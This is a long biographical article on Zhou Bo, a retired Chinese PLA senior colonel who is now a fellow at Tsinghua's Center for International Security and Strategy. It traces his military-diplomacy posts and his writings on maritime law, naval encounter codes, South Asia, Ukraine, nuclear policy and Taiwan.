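# Zhou Bo: career from PLA military diplomacy to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy

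## From the air force to the defence ministry's foreign affairs staff, 1979 to the early 2010s

Zhou Bo (周波, born 1963) is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He handled the PLA's relations with foreign armed forces for 27 of his 41 years in uniform. He comes up in debates on military artificial intelligence (AI) because very few former Chinese officers write regularly in English for international readers, and foreign interviewers who want a Chinese military view tend to ask him about AI along with Taiwan and Ukraine. His training is in English and international relations and included no computing. At the end of a podcast from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, *Zhou Bo* (2026), the host asked whether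 AI would be the foundation of state power, and Zhou soon turned to a forecast about arms exports.

### The rank and the office

Zhou retired as a senior colonel (大校), the PLA rank between colonel and major general. The nearest British equivalent is brigadier. His work was to deal with foreigners on behalf of the people who set Chinese military policy, and his published biographies do not place him among those people.

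The PLA calls this work military diplomacy. *Chinese Military Diplomacy, 2003–2016* (Allen, Saunders and Chen, 2017), a study for the US National Defense University, cites the 2011 edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms, which includes personnel exchanges, military aid, intelligence cooperation, peacekeeping and arms control negotiations under the term. Senior-level meetings made up 83 per cent of the activity between 2003 and 2016 that the study counted. The Communist Party's leadership sets the goals, and the Central Military Commission (the party body that commands the PLA) chooses the activities. The officers who attend mostly exchange scripted talking points, and few have the authority to negotiate or to share their real views.

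That judgment comes from the American side, but Zhou's own recollection fits it. In *Zhou Bo*, an earlier episode of the same Stimson Center podcast from the start of Donald Trump's second term, the host asked whether he had kept up with friends from his time in Britain and Australia. "Sort of, but not really," Zhou answered, because in his official capacity "we actually do not encourage that much interaction". He added that as a scholar he was freer to make friends.

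Zhou's biographies are confusing because his employer changed its name twice while he worked there. Sbragia and Allen (2022), in *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*, trace the office back to a liaison division that the Central Military Commission created in 1951. It became the Foreign Affairs Office of the new defence ministry in 1955 and the Foreign Affairs Bureau in 1964. From 1965 it came under the General Staff Department, the PLA's main headquarters, but kept a second identity as a bureau of the ministry. Sbragia and Allen call the ministry's name a "veneer" for General Staff activities. In December 1998 the PLA restored the name Foreign Affairs Office and raised the office to corps grade, so that it could deal as an equal with the General Staff's intelligence department and with its counterpart in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Zhou therefore joined the Foreign Affairs Bureau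 in 1993, but his biographers use the later name for the whole period.

The office divided its work among regional and functional bureaus. Sbragia and Allen identify bureaus for Asia, for Eurasia, for the Americas and Oceania, and for West Asia and Africa, together with an Arms Control and Military Assistance Bureau and a Comprehensive Bureau (综合局). The Comprehensive Bureau is probably the General Planning Bureau named in Zhou's biographies, since the Chinese word allows either translation. Sbragia and Allen drew this list partly from a CISS page, so it is not wholly independent of Zhou's present employer.

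On 11 January 2016 the Central Military Commission replaced the PLA's four general departments with fifteen organisations under its direct control. One of these was the Office for International Military Cooperation, formerly the Foreign Affairs Office. The defence ministry has an office of the same name, apparently with the same staff; Chinese press reports in 2016 described one department with two brands. Zhou ended his military service in the new office, as director of its Center for Security Cooperation. In the acknowledgements to his collected essays, *Should the World Fear China?*, Zhou (2025) treats the old and new offices as a single employer, thanking the Office for International Military Cooperation for nearly three decades of work, although it had that name for only the last four years.

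### From Hubei to the South Asia desk

The most useful source for Zhou's early career is the Australian Army Research Centre's *Zhou Bo* (1999), a short notice published when he was 36 and had just finished a fellowship in Canberra. It gives dates where later biographies mostly list only a sequence of posts, and it appeared long before he had a public reputation to protect. He was born in Hubei, a province in central China, and took a bachelor's degree in English language and literature at the PLA Air Force Engineering College in 1983. He told the Stimson Center that he had joined the military in 1979, at fifteen or sixteen. The four-year gap suggests that he entered as a cadet and that his 41 years of service include his time as a student.

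Published sources give little detail about the next decade. CISS's *Zhou Bo*, the biography on his employer's website, lists "different posts" in the Guangzhou air force command, which covered southern China, but gives no titles, units or years. The Australian notice adds only that he had held unit, headquarters and research appointments. No one has published an account of how he moved from the air force to the foreign affairs staff in Beijing in 1993, though the obvious guess is that his English was the reason.

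There he joined the Asian bureau and worked on South Asia. Sources differ on his title. He remembers being deputy chief for South Asia by 1996, the year the PLA promoted him to lieutenant colonel. The Australian notice lists him as senior desk officer for the region in December 1999, and his book says he was "desk officer and then desk chief", without giving dates. These may be different translations of two or three successive posts. The desk covered Pakistan, which Allen and colleagues later counted as the PLA's most frequent partner after Russia and the United States, and India, with which China had an unsettled border. By the end of 1999 Zhou had been to more than twenty countries for conferences and staff visits, and he had represented the PLA in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Myanmar, Thailand and Malaysia.

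He had also belonged to the Sino-Indian border negotiation team, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, which gives no dates and does not describe his role. The two governments disagree even about the border's length. By Zhou's account, China counts about 2,000 kilometres and India 3,488, because India includes territory that it says Pakistan illegally ceded to China. Negotiators who cannot settle the border can still agree on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or rules for chance encounters between soldiers, which are meant to keep an accident from becoming a war.

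Zhou still has faith in the border agreements. Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan Valley in June 2020 with stones, clubs and fists, and twenty Indians and four Chinese died. Zhou sees it as positive that neither side tried to shoot, and takes this as a sign that the agreements had worked "to a certain extent". This is a generous reading, given that the men died while the agreements were in force, but one might expect it from someone who had sat on the negotiating team.

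### Cambridge, Harvard and Canberra

In 1996 Zhou went to the University of Cambridge for a year on a Chevening scholarship, the British government's award for foreign graduates. His interviewer at the Stimson Center thought this highly unusual for a Chinese officer of his generation. Zhou played it down, saying that the British offered about fifty places to candidates from all over China, he happened to get one, and he then had to apply to a university himself. He joined St Edmund's College and received an MPhil in international relations in 1997. His thesis was titled "Collective Security: The Role of ASEAN", the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Under collective security, a group of states agrees to treat an attack on any one of them as a concern of all. Nearly thirty years later, Zhou told the same interviewer that the war in Ukraine could end only with a collective security guarantee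 from the major powers, including China.

In 1999 Zhou took a shorter course, the senior executive programme at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. CISS also lists courses at the University of Westminster and three PLA institutions, including the National Defense University, but gives no dates for them.

From September to November 1999, Zhou was the first PLA visiting fellow at the Land Warfare Studies Centre, the Australian Army's think tank in Canberra. He had been working on the South Asia desk when India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and he spent most of the fellowship studying the consequences. The centre published the resulting study, *South Asia* (1999), as working paper number 108. It is his earliest known work on arms control.

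Zhou begins from failure. In the eighteen months after the tests the region had seen a missile race, a local war, a full nuclear weapons programme and a coup, and the international response had achieved little. He allows that perhaps nobody can do anything significant about it. He then goes through the available treaties and finds each of them blocked or distant:

- India refuses to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Pakistan is unlikely to sign while India stays out.
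- Both countries have pledged to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The coup in Pakistan and the US Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty have made this more remote.
- A treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads, is negotiable, but only as a long-term objective, and it does not depend on India and Pakistan alone.

The coup and the Senate vote took place on consecutive days in mid-October 1999, so Zhou must have been revising his assessment in Canberra as the news came in.

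He expects India and Pakistan not to test again, but to spare no effort to modernise and deploy their weapons. That forecast held for at least the next quarter of a century. The question about disarmament, he writes, is "never why, but how and when". He argues that India and Pakistan have to discover for themselves that disarming serves their national interests, and that disarmament in the rest of the world has to progress as well. He therefore proposes simultaneous work between India and Pakistan, between those two and the international community, and among all the nuclear-weapon states. He concludes that South Asian disarmament has become part of global disarmament and is harder as a result.

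This conclusion is convenient for India, which is surprising from a serving PLA officer. Indian governments had long refused to give up the nuclear option except as part of a worldwide bargain, and making progress in South Asia depend on progress everywhere would let Delhi wait. The abstract is less favourable to India in that none of its three levels is a bargain between India and China, although India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had justified the tests to President Clinton by pointing to a nuclear-armed neighbour that attacked India in 1962. The abstract treats China only as one of the nuclear-weapon states, with the same obligations as the rest. A lieutenant colonel on the South Asia desk may have had little freedom to put it any other way.

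### Africa, and some undated years

The record has no dates for Zhou's career between December 1999 and November 2006. At some point he rose to desk chief for South Asia, and then became deputy director general of the West Asia and Africa Bureau. He held that post for about six months and, he says, made only two visits to Africa before the PLA sent him to live there. From November 2006 to March 2009 he was China's defence attaché in Namibia, the embassy officer who deals with the host country's armed forces. The only source for these dates is Zhou himself, in the podcast.

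By his own account, he learned in Namibia how old and extensive China's military ties with Africa are. He told the Stimson Center that China had trained more than 10,000 African "freedom fighters" and that several African presidents had attended Chinese military institutions. He also said the fighters had helped more than fifty countries gain independence. That figure is too high, since most African colonies became independent without a guerrilla war.

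His time at the General Planning Bureau, again as deputy director general, is harder to date. His book and the CISS biography both list it between the West Asia and Africa Bureau and Namibia. CISS writes that he held his posts "successively", which suggests that the order is chronological and that he joined General Planning before November 2006. But both lists may simply group his two Beijing bureau posts before the embassy post. In that case, he would have worked at General Planning after March 2009, in years for which he otherwise has no listed post until the Center for Security Cooperation.

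China-US Focus' *Humanitarian Mission for China's Navy* (2022) introduces Zhou as having led counter-piracy efforts in the Gulf of Aden from 2009. The PLA Navy had begun its patrols there in late 2008. Neither CISS nor Zhou's own summary of his career mentions a naval command, which would have been a strange appointment for an air force man who had spent sixteen years in foreign affairs. If the description has a basis, it more likely refers to policy work in Beijing or liaison with the other navies.

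*China's Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, British Pugwash's notice for an online talk, gives Zhou a different title, that of former deputy director general for arms control in the defence ministry. British Pugwash is the British branch of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. The Foreign Affairs Office had an arms control bureau, so such a post could have existed. But CISS doesn't mention it, and neither does Zhou in the list of posts in his book, where he had every reason to include it. The organisers most likely attached the wrong bureau to a title he really held. The mistake, if it is one, flatters him by making him a former arms control official. Judging by the posts he himself claims, his known experience of arms control before the 2010s consists of the border team and the three months in Canberra.

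## Directing the Center for Security Cooperation and speaking in public, 2013 to 2020

Zhou's last military post, as director of the Center for Security Cooperation (安全合作中心), brought him closer to international security work. Sbragia and Allen link the center to China's peacekeeping and note that Chinese sources usually list it under the defence ministry. Wang's *Military officer*, a late 2017 report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes Zhou as the officer who "manages the PLA's multilateral cooperation programs".

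His daily work is harder to establish. An interview he gave after retiring, which the Middle East Media Research Institute translated as *Chinese Security Expert Zhou Bo* (2021), provides a few details. He attended a peacekeeping conference in Rwanda in 2016, and he once escorted a UN under-secretary-general to the PLA's peacekeeping training facility. On the way, the visitor told him that the UN had not decided what to do when a host government kills its own civilians. This is liaison work, much like his earlier jobs, and nothing suggests that he commanded peacekeepers or decided where they went.

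The earliest dated reference to him as director comes from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, where he lectured on maritime risk on 21 June 2017. CGTN also called him director in July 2019, using a slightly different name for the center. By December 2020, the year he retired, CISS was calling him its former director. He therefore held the post for at least two years. He could have held it for almost five, since the center's parent, the Office for International Military Cooperation, took that name in January 2016. The trip to Rwanda may be a sign of an early start.

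### The Pentagon talks of 2013

Zhou's public role began before he became director of the Center for Security Cooperation. In 2013 he led a Chinese delegation to the Pentagon to discuss the law on freedom of navigation. The only known account of the meeting is his own, in *Trust but Talk* (2025), a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo.

The dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing, oil and other resources. American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence inside China's zone. China objects, and both governments cite the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although only China has ratified it.

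By Zhou's account, the best legal experts on both sides attended and agreed on one obvious point, that states should practise "freedom of navigation and overflight" as the convention stipulates. They could not agree on what the convention's terms mean:

- **"Freedom of navigation and overflight".** The United States includes military activities such as reconnaissance. China does not.
- **"Peaceful purposes".** China considers surveillance off its coast a security threat, and therefore not peaceful. The United States considers it a lawful use of the sea.
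- **"Due regard".** The Chinese side wanted foreign navies to pay more regard to the rights and interests of the coastal state. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sets out the American reading, under which China must have due regard for the rights of states that exercise high-seas freedoms in its zone.

The commission calls China's position a minority practice. Zhou has answered that more than twenty countries, including India, Malaysia and Thailand, also oppose foreign military activities in their zones. Both claims can be true, since more than 160 states have joined the convention.

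Zhou compared the convention to a very long sausage, alluding to a remark he attributes to Bismarck about not watching laws being made. He put more weight on another point of agreement, that neither side wants an accident. He therefore argued that the two militaries should insist on good seamanship and airmanship, and work out beforehand what to do after a collision.

A memory published twelve years later deserves some caution, but an article from the time supports it. In *Freedom of Navigation* (2014), Zhou lists the same disputed terms, adds "maritime scientific research", and suggests that the two countries "look beyond the law". He doesn't mention the Pentagon visit. He proposes that the United States reduce its reconnaissance as a goodwill gesture. He also proposes that both sides speed up talks on rules of behaviour, practise the new code for encounters at sea, use their hotlines more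 and cooperate elsewhere, for example against pirates. Under the first proposal, Washington would give up part of what the lawyers were arguing about, and Zhou names no Chinese concession in return. Neither side would have to abandon its legal position to carry out the others.

He maintained this position. In China Daily's *Freedom of navigation* (2016), he wrote that the best available agreement was to disagree and show self-restraint, and he told his Peking University audience much the same a year later.

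### A code for chance encounters

Zhou writes in his Toda brief that part of the difficulty comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". American officers want to discuss safety, such as how far apart two ships should keep, but Chinese officers want to discuss security, which for them means the American patrols themselves. The Chinese officers reply that the Americans would be safest if they did not come. A confidence-building measure can deal with safety without settling the argument about security.

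The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is a measure of this kind. Twenty-one states adopted a new edition on 22 April 2014 at a naval symposium in Qingdao, which the US chief of naval operations attended, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014). Four days later Zhou explained it in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (2014). The code provides a basic communications plan and manoeuvring instructions for naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. Ships and aircraft should keep a safe speed and distance, avoid simulated attacks, and not point guns, missiles or fire-control radars at each other. When a fire-control radar locks on to a ship, the captain cannot easily tell whether it is a bluff or the start of an attack, so a rule against the practice removes one reason to shoot first.

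Zhou bases his case for the code on past incidents. A Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane in 2001, and in December 2013 the USS *Cowpens* narrowly avoided hitting a Chinese landing ship near the aircraft carrier *Liaoning*. The military hotline connected only the top levels and was "responsive rather than proactive". His model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of their ships deliberately bumping each other. He quotes the US Navy secretary as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down".

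He does not mention that the code is non-binding, a point the US Naval Institute's news service made in a passage reproduced in *Conduct for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES)* (2014) on Chuck Hill's CG Blog. He explained how China had come to accept the code only two years later. According to *Can China and the US Agree on Freedom of Navigation?* (2016), China had vetoed an earlier draft because it covered territorial waters, the belt next to the coast where a state has full sovereignty. Chinese law requires foreign warships to obtain approval before entering these waters, so Beijing held that no encounter there could be unplanned. The Qingdao meeting avoided the objection by not mentioning the territorial sea.

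Evidence that the code works is mixed. US Navy Admiral Michelle Howard called it a success after the USS *Fort Worth* used it with a Chinese warship in the South China Sea, according to U.S. Pacific Command. But the two navies had agreed beforehand to use it if they met. Zhou later cited the Pentagon's count of more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese air intercepts between the autumns of 2021 and 2023. He had given a reason for this in 2016, when he argued that the Chinese hardly see the encounters as "unplanned", because the Americans plan to come, and that the more Beijing believes this, the less willing it will be to follow the code.

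Zhou makes his least orthodox suggestion from these years in the same 2016 article. He argues that as the Chinese navy travels further, it will need to enter other countries' zones more often, and China may come to prefer a more flexible view of freedom of navigation. He asks whether China might one day allow foreign warships "innocent passage", meaning a harmless crossing of its territorial sea, without prior approval. He writes that accepting the code would look like a first step in that direction, though he doesn't say that China should allow such passage.

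### Writing about the Indian Ocean

Zhou says that he began writing in English as a hobby in 2013. His first article for the website China-US Focus appeared on 9 August that year, and the site lists thirty articles by him up to May 2017, about one every six weeks. They cover subjects including Taiwan, piracy and nuclear weapons. In June 2016 he defended China's pledge of no first use, under which it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, arguing that a country that makes such a pledge can still retaliate.

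In *The String of Pearls and the Maritime Silk Road* (2014), one of his early articles, Zhou attacked a theory from a 2005 report by the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The report alleged that China was building a "string of pearls", a chain of naval bases and listening posts from the Middle East to southern China. Zhou replied that nobody could find these bases. The PLA Navy had fought piracy in the Gulf of Aden for five years without one, and when the Seychelles offered a site in 2011, Beijing would only consider port calls. China wanted trade and safe sea lanes, he wrote, and needed "access, rather than bases". CCP Watch (2017) notes that Chinese media seized on the article when discussing whether the "string of pearls" was the same thing as Xi Jinping's Maritime Silk Road, a plan for trade and port links.

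His evidence was soon out of date, because China opened a support base in Djibouti in 2017. A single logistics base is not a string of bases, and Zhou still maintains that events have refuted the theory. He repeats this in his 2025 essay collection, but the editor has added a note there about reported Chinese outposts in Cambodia and Tajikistan.

Zhou became widely known for the article *China's subs in Indian Ocean no worry for India*, which the state-run China Daily published on 20 July 2015, after Indian newspapers had reported a Chinese submarine in Karachi. He asked what would be wrong even if such visits became regular. He wrote that four-fifths of China's oil imports crossed the Indian Ocean and that India could not secure it alone. Some Indians doubted that anyone needed a submarine to fight pirates, and he pointed out that a Dutch submarine under NATO command had helped do this in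 2010 by listening to communications between pirate vessels and warlords ashore. He suggested that an Indian submarine might visit a Chinese naval base.

The Dutch example answers the narrow point well, but his broader argument is weaker. He says that war at sea is far-fetched because the land border had been peaceful for half a century. That did not guarantee future peace, as the deaths at Galwan showed five years later. He was more cautious in *China and India need to talk, navy to navy*, a later column for the South China Morning Post, which proposed formal confidence-building measures because the two navies would probably meet more often.

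China Daily told Zhou that more than a hundred international outlets had cited the submarine article within four days. Zhou thinks they did so because no leading Chinese state newspaper had previously mentioned the submarines in the Indian Ocean.

### A military with work abroad

As director, Zhou wrote increasingly about what the PLA should do outside China. In a late 2017 article for Foreign Affairs, which Wang summarises, he argued that China could become a leader in UN peacekeeping. China had registered a standby force of 8,000 troops, and Zhou wanted it to send better engineering, transport and aviation units and more women, who could work more easily with female civilians.

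In 2018 King's College London invited Zhou to speak. The organiser told him that most people who talked about China there were foreigners, so they wanted some Chinese speakers. Zhou turned the talk into *The Future of the PLA*, an essay for Foreign Policy. He argues that a major power has to look beyond its territorial disputes, since more than a million Chinese worked overseas and Chinese property and investment abroad totalled $7 trillion. He concedes that force cannot protect all of this, but says ships already nearby can help. In 2011 a Chinese frigate left the Gulf of Aden to stand guard off Libya during the evacuation of 35,860 Chinese nationals. The essay mentions artificial intelligence once, as something that will speed the development of an "intelligent military".

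He made a similar case in CGTN's *Interview with Sr. Col. Zhou Bo* (2019), about the government's new defence white paper. He said the PLA had added protecting overseas interests and international peace to its basic task of defending territory. He also claimed that China had not used force against anybody in forty years, which overlooks the clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef in 1988. When asked why the navy sent some of its most advanced ships to chase pirates, he said that it sailed on after its patrols to get to know unfamiliar waters, and that its role went "much beyond" piracy. Indian critics had suspected in 2015 that the patrols had wider purposes of this kind.

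Hurst, his publisher, also describes him as "a regular PLA speaker" at the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly defence meeting in Singapore, but gives no dates, so it is unclear how many of these appearances came before he retired. Chinese officers sometimes speak frankly at such meetings. At Shangri-La in June 2013, according to UNCLOS Debate's *The United States, China, and Freedom of Navigation*, they confirmed that China had sent ships into the American exclusive economic zone. Three years later Zhou wrote that China had neither the capability nor the wish to answer American surveillance with "similar and frequent" missions. The statement may be true because of the word "frequent", but readers would not learn from it that China had already sent ships.

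### Personal views and official ones

Zhou calls the opinions in his collected essays "completely mine", and in the same sentence thanks the ministry office he worked for. Until at least July 2016, his bylines made that claim hard for readers to judge, because they identified him as an honorary fellow at the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institution, and left out his work for the ministry. Rediff's *'Be broad-minded to accept Chinese subs in Indian Ocean'* (2015) reported the submarine article as the opinion of "a Chinese think tank".

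Specialists on PLA messaging do not seem to have studied his articles as a group. Some analysts have treated them as evidence of what the PLA wants. For example, a Jamestown Foundation article on the Maritime Silk Road quotes his sentence about China's two purposes in the Indian Ocean and attributes it only to a fellow of the Academy. Allen and colleagues found that Chinese officers mostly deliver scripted talking points. Their finding concerns meetings rather than newspaper columns, but it is a reason for caution in reading his articles.

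The articles suggest a middle position. Zhou keeps to his government's position on American patrols, the South China Sea and Taiwan, but the thoughts on innocent passage, the explanation of China's veto and the beer do not read like a script. Still, it is hard to believe that a serving officer could write about Chinese submarines in a state newspaper without somebody's approval. Most likely he chose his own subjects and arguments within limits that his superiors accepted. The 2019 interview was different, since CGTN introduced him by his ministry post and he was there to explain a government document.

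## Retirement, Tsinghua and an international readership, 2020 onwards

Zhou retired from the PLA in 2020, after 41 years, and joined CISS as a senior fellow the same year. In his book he calls academia "a pleasant change" after a long and disciplined time in the military, though he writes that he has not lived a scholar's life.

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, was the founding director of CISS, and Da Wei, a professor, now leads it. The centre studies international security and holds talks with foreign institutes, including talks on artificial intelligence with the Brookings Institution in Washington. It also runs the China Forum, which presents Chinese experts to foreign audiences and media. CISS lists Zhou as one of the Forum's experts and, since at least February 2023, as a member of its executive committee. This role resembles his previous work, since the defence ministry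 had employed him for 27 years to deal with foreigners and the Forum has much the same purpose, though it deals with journalists and academics instead of officers.

He has also kept his ties to the armed forces. According to his CISS biography, he supervises foreign postgraduate officers at the PLA National Defense University and "speaks as a PLA delegate" at the Shangri-La Dialogue and the Munich Security Conference. The description of him as a delegate may date from before 2020, but CISS has since updated the count of his essays without removing it. If it is still accurate, he attends those conferences as part of an official delegation, and readers should treat his remarks there differently from his newspaper columns.

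### Where he publishes

CISS credits Zhou with more than 180 essays and opinion pieces. In its 2023 biography of him, it gave a figure of more than 100 in English. The 102 pieces in his 2025 collection come from fourteen publications, including Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy, the Wall Street Journal, Die Zeit and the Straits Times. Half first appeared in the South China Morning Post, an English-language daily in Hong Kong.

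Zhou thinks his articles drew attention partly because he wrote in English, mostly for publications overseas, at a time when Chinese voices were rare in the international media. Half the collection comes from one Hong Kong newspaper and some of the rest from China Daily, so most of it appeared overseas only if Hong Kong counts as overseas. But he has also written for the New York Times, which few other retired Chinese officers have done. At a lunch that Hugo Novales reported for Hong Kong's Foreign Correspondents' Club, Zhou said that being a Chinese person "who only writes in English" set him apart.

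He also gives many interviews. CISS lists the BBC, NBC, Al Jazeera, Der Spiegel, Russia Today and CGTN among the outlets that have interviewed him. In September 2026, still a senior fellow at CISS, he discussed US-China relations in *Xiangshan Forum* (2026), a video interview that the Singapore broadcaster CNA published from China's annual security conference.

### Afghanistan, Ukraine and a warning to Putin

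"In Afghanistan, China is ready to step into the void" appeared in the New York Times in August 2021, days after the Taliban took Kabul. Zhou saw an opening for Chinese investment in Afghanistan after the American withdrawal. The country has large deposits of copper and cobalt and lies on the routes of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Security was the obstacle, because Beijing worried about the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group. The Taliban's Abdul Ghani Baradar had promised Chinese officials that July that nobody would use Afghan soil against China, and Zhou's argument depends heavily on that promise. According to Zhou, both of his essays for the newspaper ran on its front pages, and an editor recommended this one for his "unique vantage point".

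Zhou did not mean that Chinese troops should replace American ones. In a June 2025 interview with Andrew Peaple of The Wire China, an online magazine, he cited Afghanistan, Vietnam and Iraq as warnings about the use of force, because a government may discover it was wrong only after people have died.

Zhou's 2022 essay for The Economist on the war in Ukraine was among the earliest Chinese views of the war to reach an international readership. He begins by asking whether a friend's enemy must also be one's own enemy, if an enemy's enemy is a friend, and answers that this is not necessarily so. Russia is China's strategic partner, but China is Ukraine's largest trading partner, so Beijing tries to balance its friendships with both. He adds that the more popular NATO becomes, the less secure Europe will be, because Europe's security depends on how NATO and Russia coexist. His framing makes the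 two friendships look symmetrical, which is hard to accept given that Russia invaded Ukraine.

In the essay, Zhou also predicted a long war, in which Putin would fight until he could declare some sort of victory, with Ukraine accepting that Crimea was Russian, promising not to join NATO, and accepting the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk. In his book, he finds that some of this has held up, and the war has certainly been long. But Russia annexed Donetsk and Luhansk in September 2022, along with two other regions, instead of leaving them independent. On a Stimson Center podcast in January 2026, Zhou recalled his forecast slightly differently, saying the American peace proposal was much what he had thought in the beginning, with Russia holding Luhansk and Donetsk and the other two regions left for negotiation.

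Zhou considers his most influential article to be "China can use its leverage with Russia to prevent a nuclear war", which the Financial Times published in October 2022. Putin had been hinting that he might use nuclear weapons. Zhou wrote that using them would open a Pandora's box that had stayed closed even during the Cold War, and would be "a moment of infinite stupidity". He argued that China could help the world by simply telling Putin not to do it.

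It is unclear how much influence the article had. On 4 November 2022 Xi Jinping told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Zhou writes that he is happy this is now "crystal-clear" Chinese policy, but he does not say that he caused it. China had already pledged no first use, so Xi could make the statement without changing doctrine. Zhou had probably said early, and more plainly, something that Beijing was already inclined to say. His plain wording was unusual, because Chinese officials do not describe anything Putin might do as "stupidity".

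In Foreign Policy he set out a larger plan. NATO would begin by pledging unilaterally not to use nuclear weapons first against Russia, then offer to stop expanding if Moscow made the same pledge. China and the United States could reach a similar agreement in Asia. Zhou believes that every nuclear power can safely make such a pledge, for the reason he gave when he defended China's in 2016. The exchange is uneven, though, because everyone can see whether NATO has admitted a new member, but nobody can check a promise about nuclear use until someone breaks it. The Asian half of the plan would require only Washington to change its policy, since China made its pledge long ago, and his 2014 proposal on reconnaissance flights was similarly one-sided.

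Zhou told The Wire China that China should enlarge its nuclear arsenal, though not to parity with the United States, until Americans gave up the idea that they could win a nuclear war. He said some Americans had called for nuclear strikes in the Taiwan Strait because the United States no longer had conventional superiority there. He wants China to keep its no-first-use pledge, which he treats as a separate matter, and considers reductions impossible while the nuclear powers' arsenals differ so much in size. In Canberra in 1999, he had treated disarmament as a question of how and when.

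### The books

Hurst published *Should the World Fear China?* in London in April 2025, and Hong Kong University Press followed in May with an edition for China, Japan and South Korea. The title is the first question Die Zeit asked Zhou in 2023, and his answer is no.

The five parts deal with China–US relations, China's neighbours, its interests, its international responsibilities and the future of the international order. The last part is the longest, at about 120 pages, and the part on China's neighbours is longer than the one on China–US relations.

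In much of the introduction, Zhou argues against the phrase "liberal international order". He holds that no such order has ever existed. In his view, Western countries created the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the trade system, but these are only parts of an order that also includes different religions, cultures, social systems and civilisations. At the Hong Kong lunch he supported this by saying that only 24 of 195 countries are full democracies. He also writes that no country has gained more than China from an open, market-driven world economy, so he thinks it has no reason to overturn the system. His disagreement with defenders of the liberal order is partly about terminology. They could accept most of his argument, since the term usually refers to the institutions and not to how many of their members are democracies.

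He compares China and Russia to parallel lines, which never meet however close they are, because China has profited from the existing order while Russia resents it. He also considers it too early to speak of a new cold war, arguing that one can identify a cold war only after the danger of a hot one has passed.

Zhou argues that the South China Sea is more dangerous than the Taiwan Strait because an incident between Chinese and American forces is more likely there. American ships and aircraft regularly come close to Chinese forces in the South China Sea, whereas governments examine every word about Taiwan, so he thinks an accident is unlikely to start a war in the strait. He expects another deadly collision like the one in 2001, though he hopes he is wrong. But he also writes that only Taiwan could draw China and the United States into a full-scale war.

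He recommends four policies for China itself: caution in the use of force, no spheres of influence, no military alliances, and no first use of nuclear weapons. China already follows these policies, or at least professes to, and he asks it to keep them as it grows stronger. He would like it to resemble Tang dynasty China, which he describes as prosperous, cosmopolitan and "loved rather than feared".

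The book's reception is hard to judge because most of the available comment is praise that Hurst selected. Rana Mitter, a historian of China at Harvard, calls Zhou "refreshingly frank", and Rosemary Foot of Oxford values his perspective but notes that readers might not always agree with him. George Yeo, a former foreign minister of Singapore, says the book offers a Chinese perspective "shorn of propaganda". Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, calls Zhou a leading voice of "soft Chinese diplomacy", which he meant as a compliment but which does not fit well with Yeo's. One of the press quotations comes from the South China Morning Post, which had published half of the book's contents. No specialist on the PLA seems to have published a long critical review.

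Hurst's author profile also lists a second book, *Ten Myths About China*. It gives no publication date, and another version of the profile omits the title, so the book may not have been published yet.

### Following Beijing and departing from it

Zhou supports his government's position on sovereignty. He told The Wire China that reunification with Taiwan "is a must" and that only the means are open. China's Anti-Secession Law sets three conditions for using force. Zhou considers a declaration of independence impossible, and knows of no foreign power strong enough to separate the island from China. The remaining condition is that Beijing concludes it has exhausted every chance of peaceful reunification. Zhou advises Taipei and Washington to let China go on believing in that chance, though Beijing alone decides what it believes.

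Peaple asked what would happen if the Taiwanese did not want to join the mainland. Zhou replied that opinion on the island might change, and that about 1.5 million Taiwanese had lived on the mainland before Covid, some with preferential treatment in Fujian province. Because those people chose to move, they are weak evidence of what the other twenty-odd million want.

Some of his defences of China are too absolute. In a May 2021 interview that MEMRI translated, he said that Chinese peacekeepers could never commit the sexual abuse that some other UN peacekeepers have, which no army can promise. He told The Wire China that China had not "killed a single foreigner overseas", a new version of his 2019 claim about forty years without force. The word "overseas" excludes the deaths at Galwan, but it excludes those at Johnson South Reef only if one accepts China's claim to the reef.

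On other subjects, Zhou says things that a serving official would be unlikely to say, most clearly about victimhood. The Communist Party still emphasizes the "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War. Zhou writes that it should have ended in 1949, citing Mao's declaration that year that the Chinese people had stood up, and that China today is the envy of the world. He thinks victimhood leads to nationalism, populism and isolationism.

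He also doubts that Washington's main purpose in Asia is to contain China. Xi said in 2023 that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing all-round containment. Zhou told the Stimson Center that it looks that way to many Chinese, "but I don't believe that". He thinks the Americans want a share in the region's prosperity and lack the means to contain China anyway. When the host, Peter Slezkine, suggested that Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan had been a great boon to the Chinese position, Zhou agreed. Without it, he said, China would have needed "a big, big excuse" for four days of exercises around the island. China's official account is that Pelosi's provocation forced it to respond.

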